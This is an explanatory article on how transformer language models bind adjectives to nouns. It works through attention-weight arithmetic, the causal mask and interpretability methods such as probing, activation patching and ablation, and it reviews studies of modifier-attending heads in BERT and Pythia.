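# How language models attach adjectives to nouns

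## Adjectives and nouns as separate tokens

The phrases "red square and blue circle" and "blue square and red circle" contain the same five words but pair the colors with different shapes. A language model, a program trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, receives the color and the shape as separate items. To answer a question about the scene a phrase describes, it has to connect each color to its shape. This is an example of the binding problem, the task of keeping track of which properties belong to which thing.

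The name comes from the study of vision. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* introduces the problem with a red square and a blue circle, then discusses the linguist Ray Jackendoff's argument that the problem is much larger in language. Even "The little star's beside a big star" requires far more bindings than two colored shapes do.

A list of features cannot distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, because both scenes contain red, blue, square and circle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates information about which features a scene contains from information about which objects it contains, and uses "binding" only for information about objects. The paper adds that objects with a shared feature make errors more likely, as in a scene with a red square,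 a blue circle and a red circle but no blue square.

Neural networks face this difficulty because they represent things as vectors (long lists of numbers) and often combine vectors by adding them, which ignores order. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. The sum of the two animals' vectors would be the same for a capybara perched on a duck. Similarly, the sum of the vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" fits both "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle". *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls this the superposition catastrophe.

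The transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate vector for every word, along with information about word order, rather than starting from a sum of word vectors. The color given by an adjective and the shape given by a noun are therefore in different vectors, and some part of the model has to carry information between them.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of the five words in the example can count as one token. Other words take several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Llama model that needs four for "Colosseum". Every token has a position in the text. In the example, "red" is first, "square" is second and "circle" is fifth.

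The model looks up a starting vector for each token. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running state at that token's position, and each layer adds its output to it. The starting vector for "square" is the same in "red square" and "blue square", so the state at "square" can differ between the two phrases only if the model brings in information about the color from the neighboring position.

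Attention heads move information between token positions. To update the state at "square", a head uses that state to compute a query, a vector that specifies what kind of position to read from. For each position it can read, the head also computes a key, which acts as a label, and a value, which holds the content to be read. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger its attention weight. The weights sum to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, transforms the result and adds it to the residual stream at "square". Each layer contains several heads, which work in parallel.

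Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the tokens an attention head attends to are separable from the information it moves. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it moves. A head could put nearly all its attention weight on "red" and move either the color or only the fact that an adjective came before.

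Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the state at one position without reading any other. The MLP at "square" can therefore respond to the combination of red and square only after an attention head has brought the color information to that position.

Models that generate text from left to right also have a causal mask, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. In "red square", information can therefore pass from "red" to "square", but the state at "red" is the same whatever noun follows. In "the square is red", the noun comes first, so information can pass only from "square" to "red". Linguists call the adjective in "red square" prenominal and the one in "the square is red" predicative.

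"Circle" comes last, so it can attend to all five positions, including both colors. Whether it attends more to "blue" depends on the queries and keys that the model learned to compute in training, not on the mask.

To choose the next token, the model converts the final state at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the phrase continues with "The square is". The model has to predict "red" from the state at "is", so information about the color must have reached that position.

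### Transfer and retrieval

The model may transfer the adjective's information to the noun. As it processes "red square", an attention head at "square" reads "red" and writes the color into the state at the noun's position. That state then represents a red square, so a head at "is" can get the color by reading the noun alone.

Alternatively, the model can retrieve the adjective when it needs it. The color stays at "red", and the state at "square" need not contain it. When the text reaches "is", an attention head there reads the color directly from "red". To do this, the model needs a link from "square" to "red" rather than to "blue". Wattenberg and Viégas compare the possible links to two devices from software: a pointer, which gives the location of a piece of data, and a shared identifier, which marks two records as belonging together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models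 Bind Entities in Context?*, propose a kind of shared identifier, matching tags that they call binding IDs. The link can also depend on order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the second thing named in the text goes with the second property named.

If a model simply added both colors to the vector for "circle", the vector would no longer show which color was the circle's own. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a solution in which the model applies a different transformation to each piece of incoming content before adding it. This puts the pieces in something like separate slots within the vector, so later components can read one without the other. They call the parallel with real attention layers suggestive but inexact.

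A model may do both, with one head copying the color to "square" early on and another fetching the original from "red" at the end. Copying the color does not remove it from "red", since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it.

### Misbinding and leakage

Either arrangement can fail. A head at "circle" may copy "red" along with "blue", or a head at "is" may fetch the wrong color. In both cases, the model may then continue "The circle is" with "red". This error is called misbinding, which means attaching a modifier (a descriptive word or phrase) to the wrong noun.

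Leakage is broader, covering any influence of a word on something it does not describe, even where no noun ends up with the wrong adjective. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model continued with "school bus driver". The color of school buses appears to have influenced the choice of job, although the answer does not misassign "yellow". Leakage can also stay inside the model, as when the state at "circle" holds a trace of red but the model still answers "blue".

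Terminology varies between fields. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generation, uses "color leakage" for the failure to bind colors to objects. If the image generated from its prompt "a red apple and a blue cup" shows a red cup, that is a misbinding in the sense used here. If the color spreads only to the surroundings, that is leakage but not misbinding.

### Attention weights, probes and interventions

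Transfer and retrieval both produce the answer "red", so a correct answer is not enough to tell which one the model used. Researchers have to examine the model's internal states, and they have three main kinds of evidence.

Attention weights are the easiest to get, because the model computes them anyway. If a head at "square" puts most of its weight on "red", it could have carried the color to "square". The weight does not show what the head carried, how much of it arrived, or whether any later layer used it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that weights do not account for the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a small vector may contribute little. In later layers, a position can also hold information from earlier words. The state at "blue" may contain material from "red" and "square",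 so a head at "circle" that reads "blue" could pick up some red too.

Jain and Wallace (2019) made the best-known version of the general warning in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that very different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction, so the pattern cannot be the explanation. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), a reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" objected that the alternative patterns do not perform as reliably as the ones a model learns. This exchange left open how useful attention weights are, but for the study of binding they are a reasonable way to choose which heads to test more closely.

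A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's states. To look for transfer, they could run the model on many phrases, record the state at each noun, and train the probe to name the preceding color from that state alone. If the probe succeeds on new phrases, the noun's position contains information about the color. Ferrando and colleagues caution that a probe may learn the task by itself instead of reading out what the model encoded, so researchers compare it with controls such as a probe on randomized data. A probe might also recover both blue and red equally well at "circle", which would not show which color belongs to the circle.

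Even a very accurate probe shows only a correlation. The color may be present at the noun without affecting the answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on philosophical work that counts an internal feature as a representation only if it plays a causal role in what the model does. To test for such a role, researchers have to change the model's internal state at the noun and see whether the output changes.

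Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. To test whether the color transfers from adjective to noun, researchers might run the model on "green square and blue circle. The square is" and save the state at the first "square" from some layer. They then run the model on "red square and blue circle. The square is", replace the state at the same position and layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer moves from "red" toward "green", the noun's position carried the color at that layer and the rest of the model used it. If the answer stays the same, the color reached the answer by another route or had not yet reached the noun, so researchers repeat the test across layers and positions.

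Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) emphasize in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only what differs between the two runs. Here, only the color of the square differs. If the saved state had come from "blue square and red circle", both colors would have changed, and the result would be harder to interpret.

Replacing the state at "red" with one for "green" in an early layer can change the answer whether the model reads the color from the adjective or the noun, because an attention head at "square" may copy the new color. Feng and Steinhardt prevent this copying by freezing the states at the other positions in the context, so that the new state can affect only the question that follows. If the answer still changes, the model must be reading the color from the adjective.

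The direction of the patch also matters. Patching a state from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one can show that the state is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching in the opposite direction can show that it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. When random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. However, corrupting the head's output in a normal run does remove the answer. A head that copies "red" onto "square" could likewise turn out to be necessary but not sufficient.

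In ablation, researchers disable a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. If the model can then no longer name the color of the square, it probably needed that component. The inference is weaker with zeros, because they can push the model into states it never otherwise reaches, and the failure may reflect general damage. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model that both transfers and retrieves can use one route when the other is disabled, and some models have backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones.

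All interventions support conclusions only about the kinds of phrases that researchers tried. Their interpretation can also change with the method or metric, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns. For example, a patch might raise the score of "green" a good deal but leave it just below "red". Anyone who counted only the model's top answers would record no effect.

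## One attention head worked through on "red square and blue circle"

An attention head at "circle" may bring in almost pure blue, an even mixture of red and blue, or mostly blue with some red, depending on the scores it gives the five tokens. The phrase is short enough to work out the weights by hand. The scores in this example are invented, so the results follow from the transformer architecture and are not findings about trained models.

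### From scores to attention weights

For each position j that a head at position i can read, the head computes a score from the query qᵢ and the key kⱼ:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total over all readable positions:

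aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Finally, the head multiplies each value vector vⱼ by its weight and adds up the results:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ already includes the transformation that the head applies before it writes to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues use the same shortcut, merging two of the head's matrices into one.

Suppose the head at "circle" gives "blue" a score of 4 and each of the other four tokens, including "circle" itself, a score of 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the weight on "blue" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 4), or 0.93. The other tokens each get 1 / 58.6, or 0.017, so almost all the color information that the head moves to "circle" comes from "blue" and very little from "red".

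However, a head that responded only to "blue" would not help with "red circle". A more general head might give every color word a score of 4. "Red" and "blue" then get 0.49 each, and the head writes an even mixture of the two. If the value vectors depend only on the words, the head writes the same mixture at "circle" in "blue square and red circle", so later layers could not use this output to determine which color belongs to the circle.

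The head can do better if its scores also depend on distance. Suppose it adds 2 to the score of a color word directly before the noun. "Blue" now scores 6 and "red" still scores 4, so "blue" gets 0.875 of the attention and "red" gets 0.12.

| Scores at "circle" | red | square | and | blue | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" 4, all others 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.93 | 0.017 |
| Both colors 4, others 0 | 0.49 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.49 | 0.009 |
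| "Blue" 6, "red" 4, others 0 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.875 | 0.002 |

Both colors' weights have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

weight on "blue" / weight on "red" = e^(score of "blue" − score of "red")

Equal scores give a ratio of 1 to 1, a difference of 2 gives 7.4 to 1, a difference of 4 gives about 55 to 1, and a difference of 4.6 gives about 100 to 1. No finite difference brings the weight on "red" down to zero, so a little red gets through unless its value vector contributes nothing. This leakage becomes misbinding only if the model then treats the circle as red, which is less likely when the head has written seven times as much blue as red.

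Real attention scores can also combine a general match with a more specific one. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" when "Aunt" appears again in a text that has already mentioned Aunt Sally. The heads responsible combined a match to any name with a match to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. In the color example, the score of 4 for any color word resembles the general match, and the extra 2 for the neighboring word makes the choice specific. Kamath and colleagues point out that explaining one position's score does not fully explain the attention pattern, because each position's weight also depends on the other positions'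 scores.

### Score differences in longer texts

Adding more words to the text lowers the weights on "blue" and "red" but leaves their ratio unchanged. If "blue" scores 4 and 999 other tokens each score 0, "blue" gets only 0.05 of the attention. Other color words lower the right color's weight more than most words do. If the right color scores 2 higher than each of nine wrong colors, it gets only 45% of the weight that goes to colors, although that is still more than any single wrong color gets.

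*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a general version of this. If scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the lead in score a token needs to keep the same weight grows with the logarithm of the text's length. To keep a weight of 0.9 when all other tokens have equal scores, a token needs a lead of 3.6 among five tokens and 9.1 among a thousand.

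The same work considers α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. With α set to 2, a token that scores at least 1 higher than every other token gets all the weight, however long the text. "Blue" with a score of 6 would then get 1 and "red" with a score of 4 would get 0. If both colors scored 4, they would still get half each, because a sharper function can only enlarge differences that already exist between scores.

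### Separate states and a single sum

Even a head that always attended to the right color would not preserve the pairing if the model then added all the states together. As with the duck and the capybara, a plain sum of the word vectors would be the same for either pairing.

Storing each noun's color at that noun's position preserves the pairing. Let r, s, b and c stand for the vectors of "red", "square", "blue" and "circle". Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds to each token's state the previous token's state multiplied by a matrix A. The state at "square" becomes s + Ar, and the state at "circle" becomes c + Ab. Swapping the colors gives s + Ab and c + Ar instead. A later head can get the square's color by reading the state at "square", if it can distinguish that state from the one at "circle".

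Adding up these improved states loses the pairing again, because the total for the two nouns is s + c + A(r + b) whichever color goes with which shape. This affects some applications that average the states at all positions to get a single vector for a text. To preserve the pairing after averaging, the model has to combine color and shape in a way that addition does not undo. An MLP at "square" could do this by responding to red and square together and writing a vector specific to red squares.

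Leakage does not make the pairing recoverable from the total either. With the extra 2 for a neighboring color word, "square" receives 0.998 of red, while "circle" receives 0.875 of blue and 0.12 of red. The total has more red than blue only because red came first, and "red circle and blue square" has almost the same total.

Older recurrent networks had a related limitation. At each step of a translation, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network kept its state in one vector. *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that attention changed this by making a whole set of vectors available, which gives models variable binding, the ability to connect a specific value to a specific role. A single vector can still encode a pairing if the network has learned a suitable code, so the argument is about what the architecture makes easy and how well it generalizes.

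A transformer's state at the last token is also a single vector and can in principle include everything in the text. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024), Springer, Kotha and colleagues found that this state is a fragile summary. When they tested Mistral-7B on pairs of similar sentences, the last token's state worked well until they appended one random token to each sentence.

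### What the causal mask rules out

The causal mask adds 0 to the score of each position a token may read and minus infinity to the score of each later position, as *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (Katz, Ringel and colleagues, 2024) describes. Since e raised to minus infinity is zero, later positions get no weight.

A head at "square" can therefore read only "red" and "square". If it gives every color word a score of 4, "red" gets an attention weight of 0.98 and "blue" gets exactly 0. Adding layers does not change this, because the state at "square" in each layer depends only on the previous layer's states at "red" and "square", neither of which contains information about "blue". The wrong color can therefore reach "circle" but not "square". "Red" can influence four later positions, while "blue" can influence only one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes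 this as a general bias of causal models toward earlier tokens.

The mask also limits what the keys can contain. The state at "red" does not depend on the noun that follows, so its key cannot mark it as the square's color. The head must use something else, such as distance, to avoid attending from "circle" to "red". The key at "blue" can help, because "blue" comes after "red" and its key can encode that it is the second color. An earlier layer could also have copied information about "square" and "and" into the state at "circle", which would change its query.

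In the French "carré rouge" ("red square", literally "square red"), the color follows the noun, so the noun's position never receives it, as in "the square is red". The English-style head does worse in "carré rouge et cercle bleu", because at "cercle" ("circle") it can attend to "rouge" but not "bleu". A score of 4 for any color word then puts 0.95 of its weight on the wrong color. A model that handles such phrases well has to suppress this head at "cercle" and do the binding later, perhaps at "bleu", which can attend to the noun before it.

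The noun's position could still help the model retrieve the color, even if a probe fails to find red at "carré". Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, derive from the mask that an item's state cannot encode a value that comes after it, but can serve as an address. The state at "carré" might hold a tag that the model also attaches to "rouge", and a later head could use the tag to find the color.

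The results of an early probing experiment are consistent with the basic prediction about the mask. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) tested whether a model's states contained information about the object noun of a sentence. In an early GPT model, the probes performed at chance on every token before that noun. In BERT, a bidirectional model, they detected the noun's number and animacy (whether it names a living thing) across the sentence.

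No published study appears to have directly tested where a model puts the content of an adjective in phrases like "carré rouge". The nearest evidence comes from *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025), a study of translation models. When the input had a wrong article, attention went mainly to adjectives and nouns in English, and mainly to nouns in French. The paper attributes the difference partly to adjective order and partly to the fact that some French adjectives do not change with the noun's gender or number, which makes them less useful for correcting an article. The measurements average attention over parts of speech, so they do not show whether an adjective's content reached its own noun.

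### Ways around the mask

A bidirectional encoder has no such mask, so every position can attend to every other. "Carré" can attend to "rouge", and "square" can attend to "blue", which means the colors can be confused at the first noun too. If both color words score 4 at "square", they get equal weight there, and the encoder needs something like the extra 2 for "red" to separate them.

Some text encoders have a causal mask, so each token's state can include information only from that token and earlier ones. *Magnet* (2024), a study of how image generators assign colors to the wrong objects, notes that this is true of the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) works within this limit by rewriting the prompt. For "a blue banana and a green vase", it adds a copy of each noun phrase before the original prompt and puts a phrase about the object's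 placement before each copy. The copied nouns come after the placement phrases, so their states can include the placement information.

Repeating a text has a similar effect in a causal language model. In "carré rouge, carré rouge", the second "carré" can attend to the first "rouge". Springer and colleagues tested the idea on Mistral-7B with sentences that began identically but ended differently. When a sentence appears only once, the states for the shared beginning are identical, because they cannot include information from later words. When each sentence appeared twice, the states for the same words in the second copy were usually more similar if the endings had similar meanings. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that labeling individual tokens improved with each additional repetition.

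Repeating the prompt also helps chat models. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods did not help, so the gain did not come from length alone. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this because models often restate the question when they reason.

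Another option is to remove the mask within the prompt, since the model receives the whole prompt at once. Katz and colleagues did this for seven models with a short round of further training, and average accuracy on commonsense questions rose for all of them. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 78.1% to 84.1%. The further training was essential. A small Llama model trained with the mask and tested without it scored zero on two of the question sets, so a model trained with the mask evidently cannot use later tokens just because they become available. These repetition and masking experiments measured general performance, so they don't show how much either change helps with adjectives.

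### Longer descriptions

A head that always reads one token back would link "blue" to "circle", but at "square" in "small red square" it would read "red" and miss "small". A head that gives every adjective a score of 4 reads both, with a weight of just under 0.5 each. Equal weights are correct here because both adjectives describe the square, but at "circle" in "red square and blue circle" they don't distinguish the circle's color from the square's.

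Two layers of heads that read only one token back can also attach "small" and "red" to "square". The first layer copies "small" to "red", and the second copies the combined content from "red" to "square". But four such layers can pass "red" through "square", "and" and "blue" to "circle", so this route can also give "circle" the wrong color.

In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026), researchers split up noun phrases with several modifiers so that each noun kept only one, then trained small models on the resulting text. The models still developed human-like preferences for how to order several modifiers. These preferences do not show where the models move each modifier's content.

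The phrase "red, slightly worn square" is harder. Counting the comma, "red" is four tokens before "square", the same distance as from "red" to "circle" in "red square and blue circle". Suppose a head gives each adjective a score of 4 and adds 2 for the one directly before the noun. "Worn" then gets an attention weight of 0.875 and "red" gets 0.12, the same weights that "blue" and "red" got at "circle". The low weight on "red" is now a problem, because "red" does describe the square. To treat the two phrases differently, the head needs information about the words in between, especially whether another noun has come after "red". *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that some heads in the Pythia models do find the relevant earlier word across inserted text.

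In "red square and circle", "red" may describe only the square or both shapes. A head at "circle" that gives color words a score of 4 puts 0.95 of its weight on "red", which is correct only if "red" describes both. *Cross-linguistically Consistent Semantic and Syntactic Annotation of Child-directed Speech* (2021) explains that Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme for marking which words depend on which, does not record which of the joined nouns a modifier describes. The researchers needed a rule to convert these annotations into logical formulas, so they applied the modifier to the first noun only. A test of binding that used the same rule would count any red at "circle" as leakage, even when the writer meant both shapes to be red.

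## How "lamb" finds "marinated" in the Pythia models

Research on attention heads that follow grammar began with bidirectional encoders. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested all 144 heads in BERT-base on Wall Street Journal articles annotated for grammar. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction and checked whether the annotation linked the two. One head in the fourth layer linked 75.6% of adjectives to the right noun. Always predicting the next word would have been right 68.3% of the time.

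In that head, the adjective attends to the noun, so in "red square" information passes from "square" to "red". A causal model cannot do this, because "red" cannot attend to a word that comes later. Clark and colleagues tested both directions, and for nearly every grammatical relation the most accurate head ran from the dependent word (here the adjective) to the word it depends on. They think this is because an adjective depends on one noun, while a noun can have several dependents, so there is no single correct word for it to attend to.

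Two other studies scored the directions separately. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) examined the encoders of English–Russian translation models, and *Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) examined BERT again, using a different annotation scheme. Each row of the table gives the percentage accuracy of the best single head and of a rule that always picks the most common relative position. The rows use different texts, so only figures within a row are comparable.

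| Model | Adjective attends to noun | Noun attends to adjective | Fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Clark and colleagues) | 75.6 | not given | 68.3 |
| BERT (Limisiewicz and colleagues) | 90.6 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| Translation, WMT data (Voita and colleagues) | 82 | 74 | 72 |
| Translation, subtitles (Voita and colleagues) | 81 | 81 | 80 |

No head did much better than the fixed rule when the noun attends to the adjective, as it must in a causal model. Even the heads that attend from the adjective to the noun may not be specific to adjectives. The BERT head that Clark and colleagues found was also their best for linking auxiliary verbs to main verbs, so it may just attend to the main word of a phrase a little to the right.

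Limisiewicz and colleagues found that two BERT heads split adjective-noun links by distance, which a fixed rule would not produce. One linked adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, and the other covered longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy".

### Measuring a change in "lamb"

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, published in November 2025, Pamela Rivière and Sean Trott studied attention from a noun back to the adjective before it, the direction a causal mask allows. They used Pythia, a family of open models that generate text from left to right. The models are small and old by current standards, but their developers released copies saved throughout training, so researchers can see when an attention head acquires its behavior.

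The study uses words with more than one meaning. "Lamb" is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", and only the modifier shows which meaning is intended. Any difference between the model's two states at "lamb" must therefore come from the modifier.

The sentences come from the dataset in *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021), which has four nearly identical sentences for each ambiguous word, two for each meaning. For "bat", the sentences are "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". Some of the modifiers, such as "fruit" and "baseball", are nouns. Seventy-seven students rated how related two uses of a word were, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). The typical rating was 4 for two uses with the same meaning and 1 for two with different meanings. Four sentences make six pairs, so the 84 nouns in the dataset give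 the 504 pairs that Rivière and Trott used.

For each pair, they ran a model on both sentences and measured the cosine distance between the two state vectors at the noun, which depends on the angle between them. They then used R² to measure how well these distances predicted the human ratings. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

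The smallest model, with 14 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), reached an R² of 0.15. The 410-million-parameter model reached 0.524, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model reached 0.598. The corresponding figure for human raters is 0.64. Most of the improvement came between 14 million and 410 million parameters, and making the model about 17 times larger after that added only 0.07.

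To match the ratings and produce a high R², the states at a noun have to differ more when the modifier changes the noun's meaning than when it adds a detail. A head that only copied the modifier onto the noun would not achieve this, because it would also make the state at "bat" differ between "fruit bat" and "furry bat", although both are the animal. The score therefore also depends on what the model does at the noun after it receives the modifier's information.

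The score may also depend largely on a simple division into two meanings. Trott and Bergen found that a formula that used only whether a pair had the same meaning, and whether dictionaries treat the two meanings as related, had an R² of 0.66 on the full dataset, which also includes verbs. Distances from BERT and an older model, ELMo, together had an R² of 0.37. So a model could score well by separating meat from animal, without representing marinating in any detail.

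### When the heads appear in training

The scores rose sharply early in training, between about steps 1,000 and 2,000 (a step is one update of the model's parameters). At about the same time, two heads in the third layer of the smallest model, Pythia-14M, began to attend strongly from the noun to its modifier. One of them, head (3,2), gives the modifier an average weight of 0.76. In a five-token sentence where the other four tokens had equal attention scores, the modifier's score before the softmax would have to be about 2.5 higher than theirs to get that weight. Changes in some heads' attention accounted for up to 77% of the variation in how R² changed during training.

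Much else changes in the same period, so the timing alone cannot show that these heads caused the improvement. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how strongly heads in four Pythia models attend to the previous token. This attention emerged between steps 512 and 2,000, the same period as the attention to modifiers. It started slightly earlier and became stronger in the larger models.

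More specialized heads also appear then. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that heads that follow grammatical relations emerge rapidly in Pythia after about 2 billion tokens of training, or roughly 1,000 steps. So do induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time. The timing depends on more than the amount of training text. In small GPT-2 models that Aoyama and Wilcox trained, the transition came at around 64 million tokens, and it shifted when they changed how much text the model processed per update.

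Rivière and Trott also tested word order by comparing the probability that Pythia-14M gave to a phrase such as "wooden beam" with the probability it gave to "beam wooden". The model's preference for the correct order changed abruptly too, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and it predicted R² better than the training step did. So the model was learning that modifiers come before nouns at around the same time as it was learning how they affect a noun's meaning.

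Rivière and Trott repeated the analysis on nine versions of Pythia-14M, trained on the same data from different random starting values. In each version, attention to the modifier changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the others. The label (3,2) therefore identifies a head in one trained model, and researchers have to find its counterpart in another model by examining how the heads behave.

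Experiments on BERT give stronger evidence that heads of this general kind matter for learning. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) saw grammatical heads form within a short window, followed by a jump in accuracy on a test of English grammar. When they trained BERT models with a penalty on attention between grammatically connected words, those models never developed the more complex grammatical abilities. The penalty covered all grammatical relations, so the experiment does not isolate the one between adjective and noun.

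### Looking past the neighboring word

A head that always attends to the previous token would also attend to "marinated", since the modifier comes directly before the noun. To find out whether the heads do more than this, Rivière and Trott compared each head's attention to the modifier with its average attention to preceding tokens in general. In Pythia-14M, both (3,1) and (3,2) gave the modifier significantly more attention at some point in training, but only (3,2) still did at the end. In Pythia-410M, 11 heads passed the test.

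This rules out a head that attends equally to all neighbors, but several simpler explanations remain. In "He saw a furry bat", the other neighboring pairs include "a" attending to "saw" and "saw" attending to "He". A head could attend to "furry" more than its average because it attends more to rarer or more descriptive words, or because it attends back more strongly from nouns, without responding to the relation between the adjective and the noun.

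The second test separated the modifier from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head (3,2), which had shown the clearest preference for modifiers in the original sentences, now attended mainly to "of", the word directly before the noun, so its preference depended on the modifier's position. Only (3,1) continued to attend to "friendly", two words further back. Other heads in layers 1, 2 and 4 put considerable weight on the end of the inserted phrase, although they had ignored the modifier when it was directly before the noun. Rivière and Trott suggest that these heads may respond to very common words such as "of".

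Several heads in Pythia-410M attended to the modifier across the inserted words, including (1,7) and (1,14) in the first layer, (6,4) in the sixth and (24,8) in the last. A first-layer head receives only the words' starting vectors and positions, with no context from earlier attention, so it cannot have parsed "friendly sort of lamb" before attending to "friendly". A preference for descriptive words over "sort" and "of" would be enough to explain its attention.

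In the third test, the clue was a verb or a noun instead of a modifier. In "He swung the bat", the verb shows that the bat is a wooden one. In "The pond was drained", the noun "pond" clarifies the ambiguous word "drained". Pythia-14M used almost entirely separate sets of heads for the two kinds of clue, mostly in its last layer, the sixth. Neither set overlapped much with the heads that attended to modifiers, though (3,1) may have attended to noun clues for a time around step 1,000.

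In Pythia-410M, heads (1,7), (1,14), (4,7) and (6,10) attended to the clue whatever its part of speech. Others had a clear preference, such as (6,5) for nouns and (4,4) for verbs. Rivière and Trott tentatively suggest that a larger model has room for more abstract functions, while the small model's heads perform narrower operations that happen to help with ambiguous nouns. However, the third test changes distance as well as part of speech. "Swung" and "pond" are both two words before the ambiguous word, so a head that attends only to the previous token would fail even if it treated verbs and adjectives alike.

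### Disabling the heads

Rivière and Trott also ran ablations to see whether the models need these heads. They took the learned matrices that produce a head's queries and keys and either set both to zero or restored their values from the first step of training. They then measured R² again. As a control, they did the same to two other heads in the layer, (3,3) and (3,4).

In Pythia-14M, disabling the heads that attend to modifiers clearly reduced the score. At the best layer and across all of training, zeroing their matrices lowered R² by about 0.03 more than zeroing those of the control heads. Relative to the intact model's score, the extra loss was 21 percentage points. Restoring the matrices' early values produced a larger extra loss of 0.05 in R², or 33 points. Both losses are substantial because the intact model's score is only 0.15.

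Disabling (3,1) did more harm early in training, while disabling (3,2) did more harm later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton", meaning that one head takes over another's work. The trained model therefore relies more on (3,2), the head that failed to find "friendly" across "sort of". This doesn't matter for the original sentences, because the modifier is always next to the noun.

Researchers chose six heads in Pythia-410M for their high average across five measures, including attention to modifiers, verbs and nouns, and the link to R² during training. As a control, they paired each with a lower-scoring head from the same layer. Zeroing the chosen heads lowered R² by only about 0.001 more than zeroing the controls, averaged over layers. The difference was mostly in the first 12 layers, and there was none at the model's best layer, the 24th and last.

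The choice of heads may have contributed to this weak result. Rivière and Trott selected heads that worked on many kinds of sentence, but measured the loss only on the original sentences, where the modifier is next to the noun. They acknowledge that the most versatile heads may not be the ones that contribute most on those sentences. They had no human ratings for sentences such as "friendly sort of lamb", so they could not measure the loss on them.

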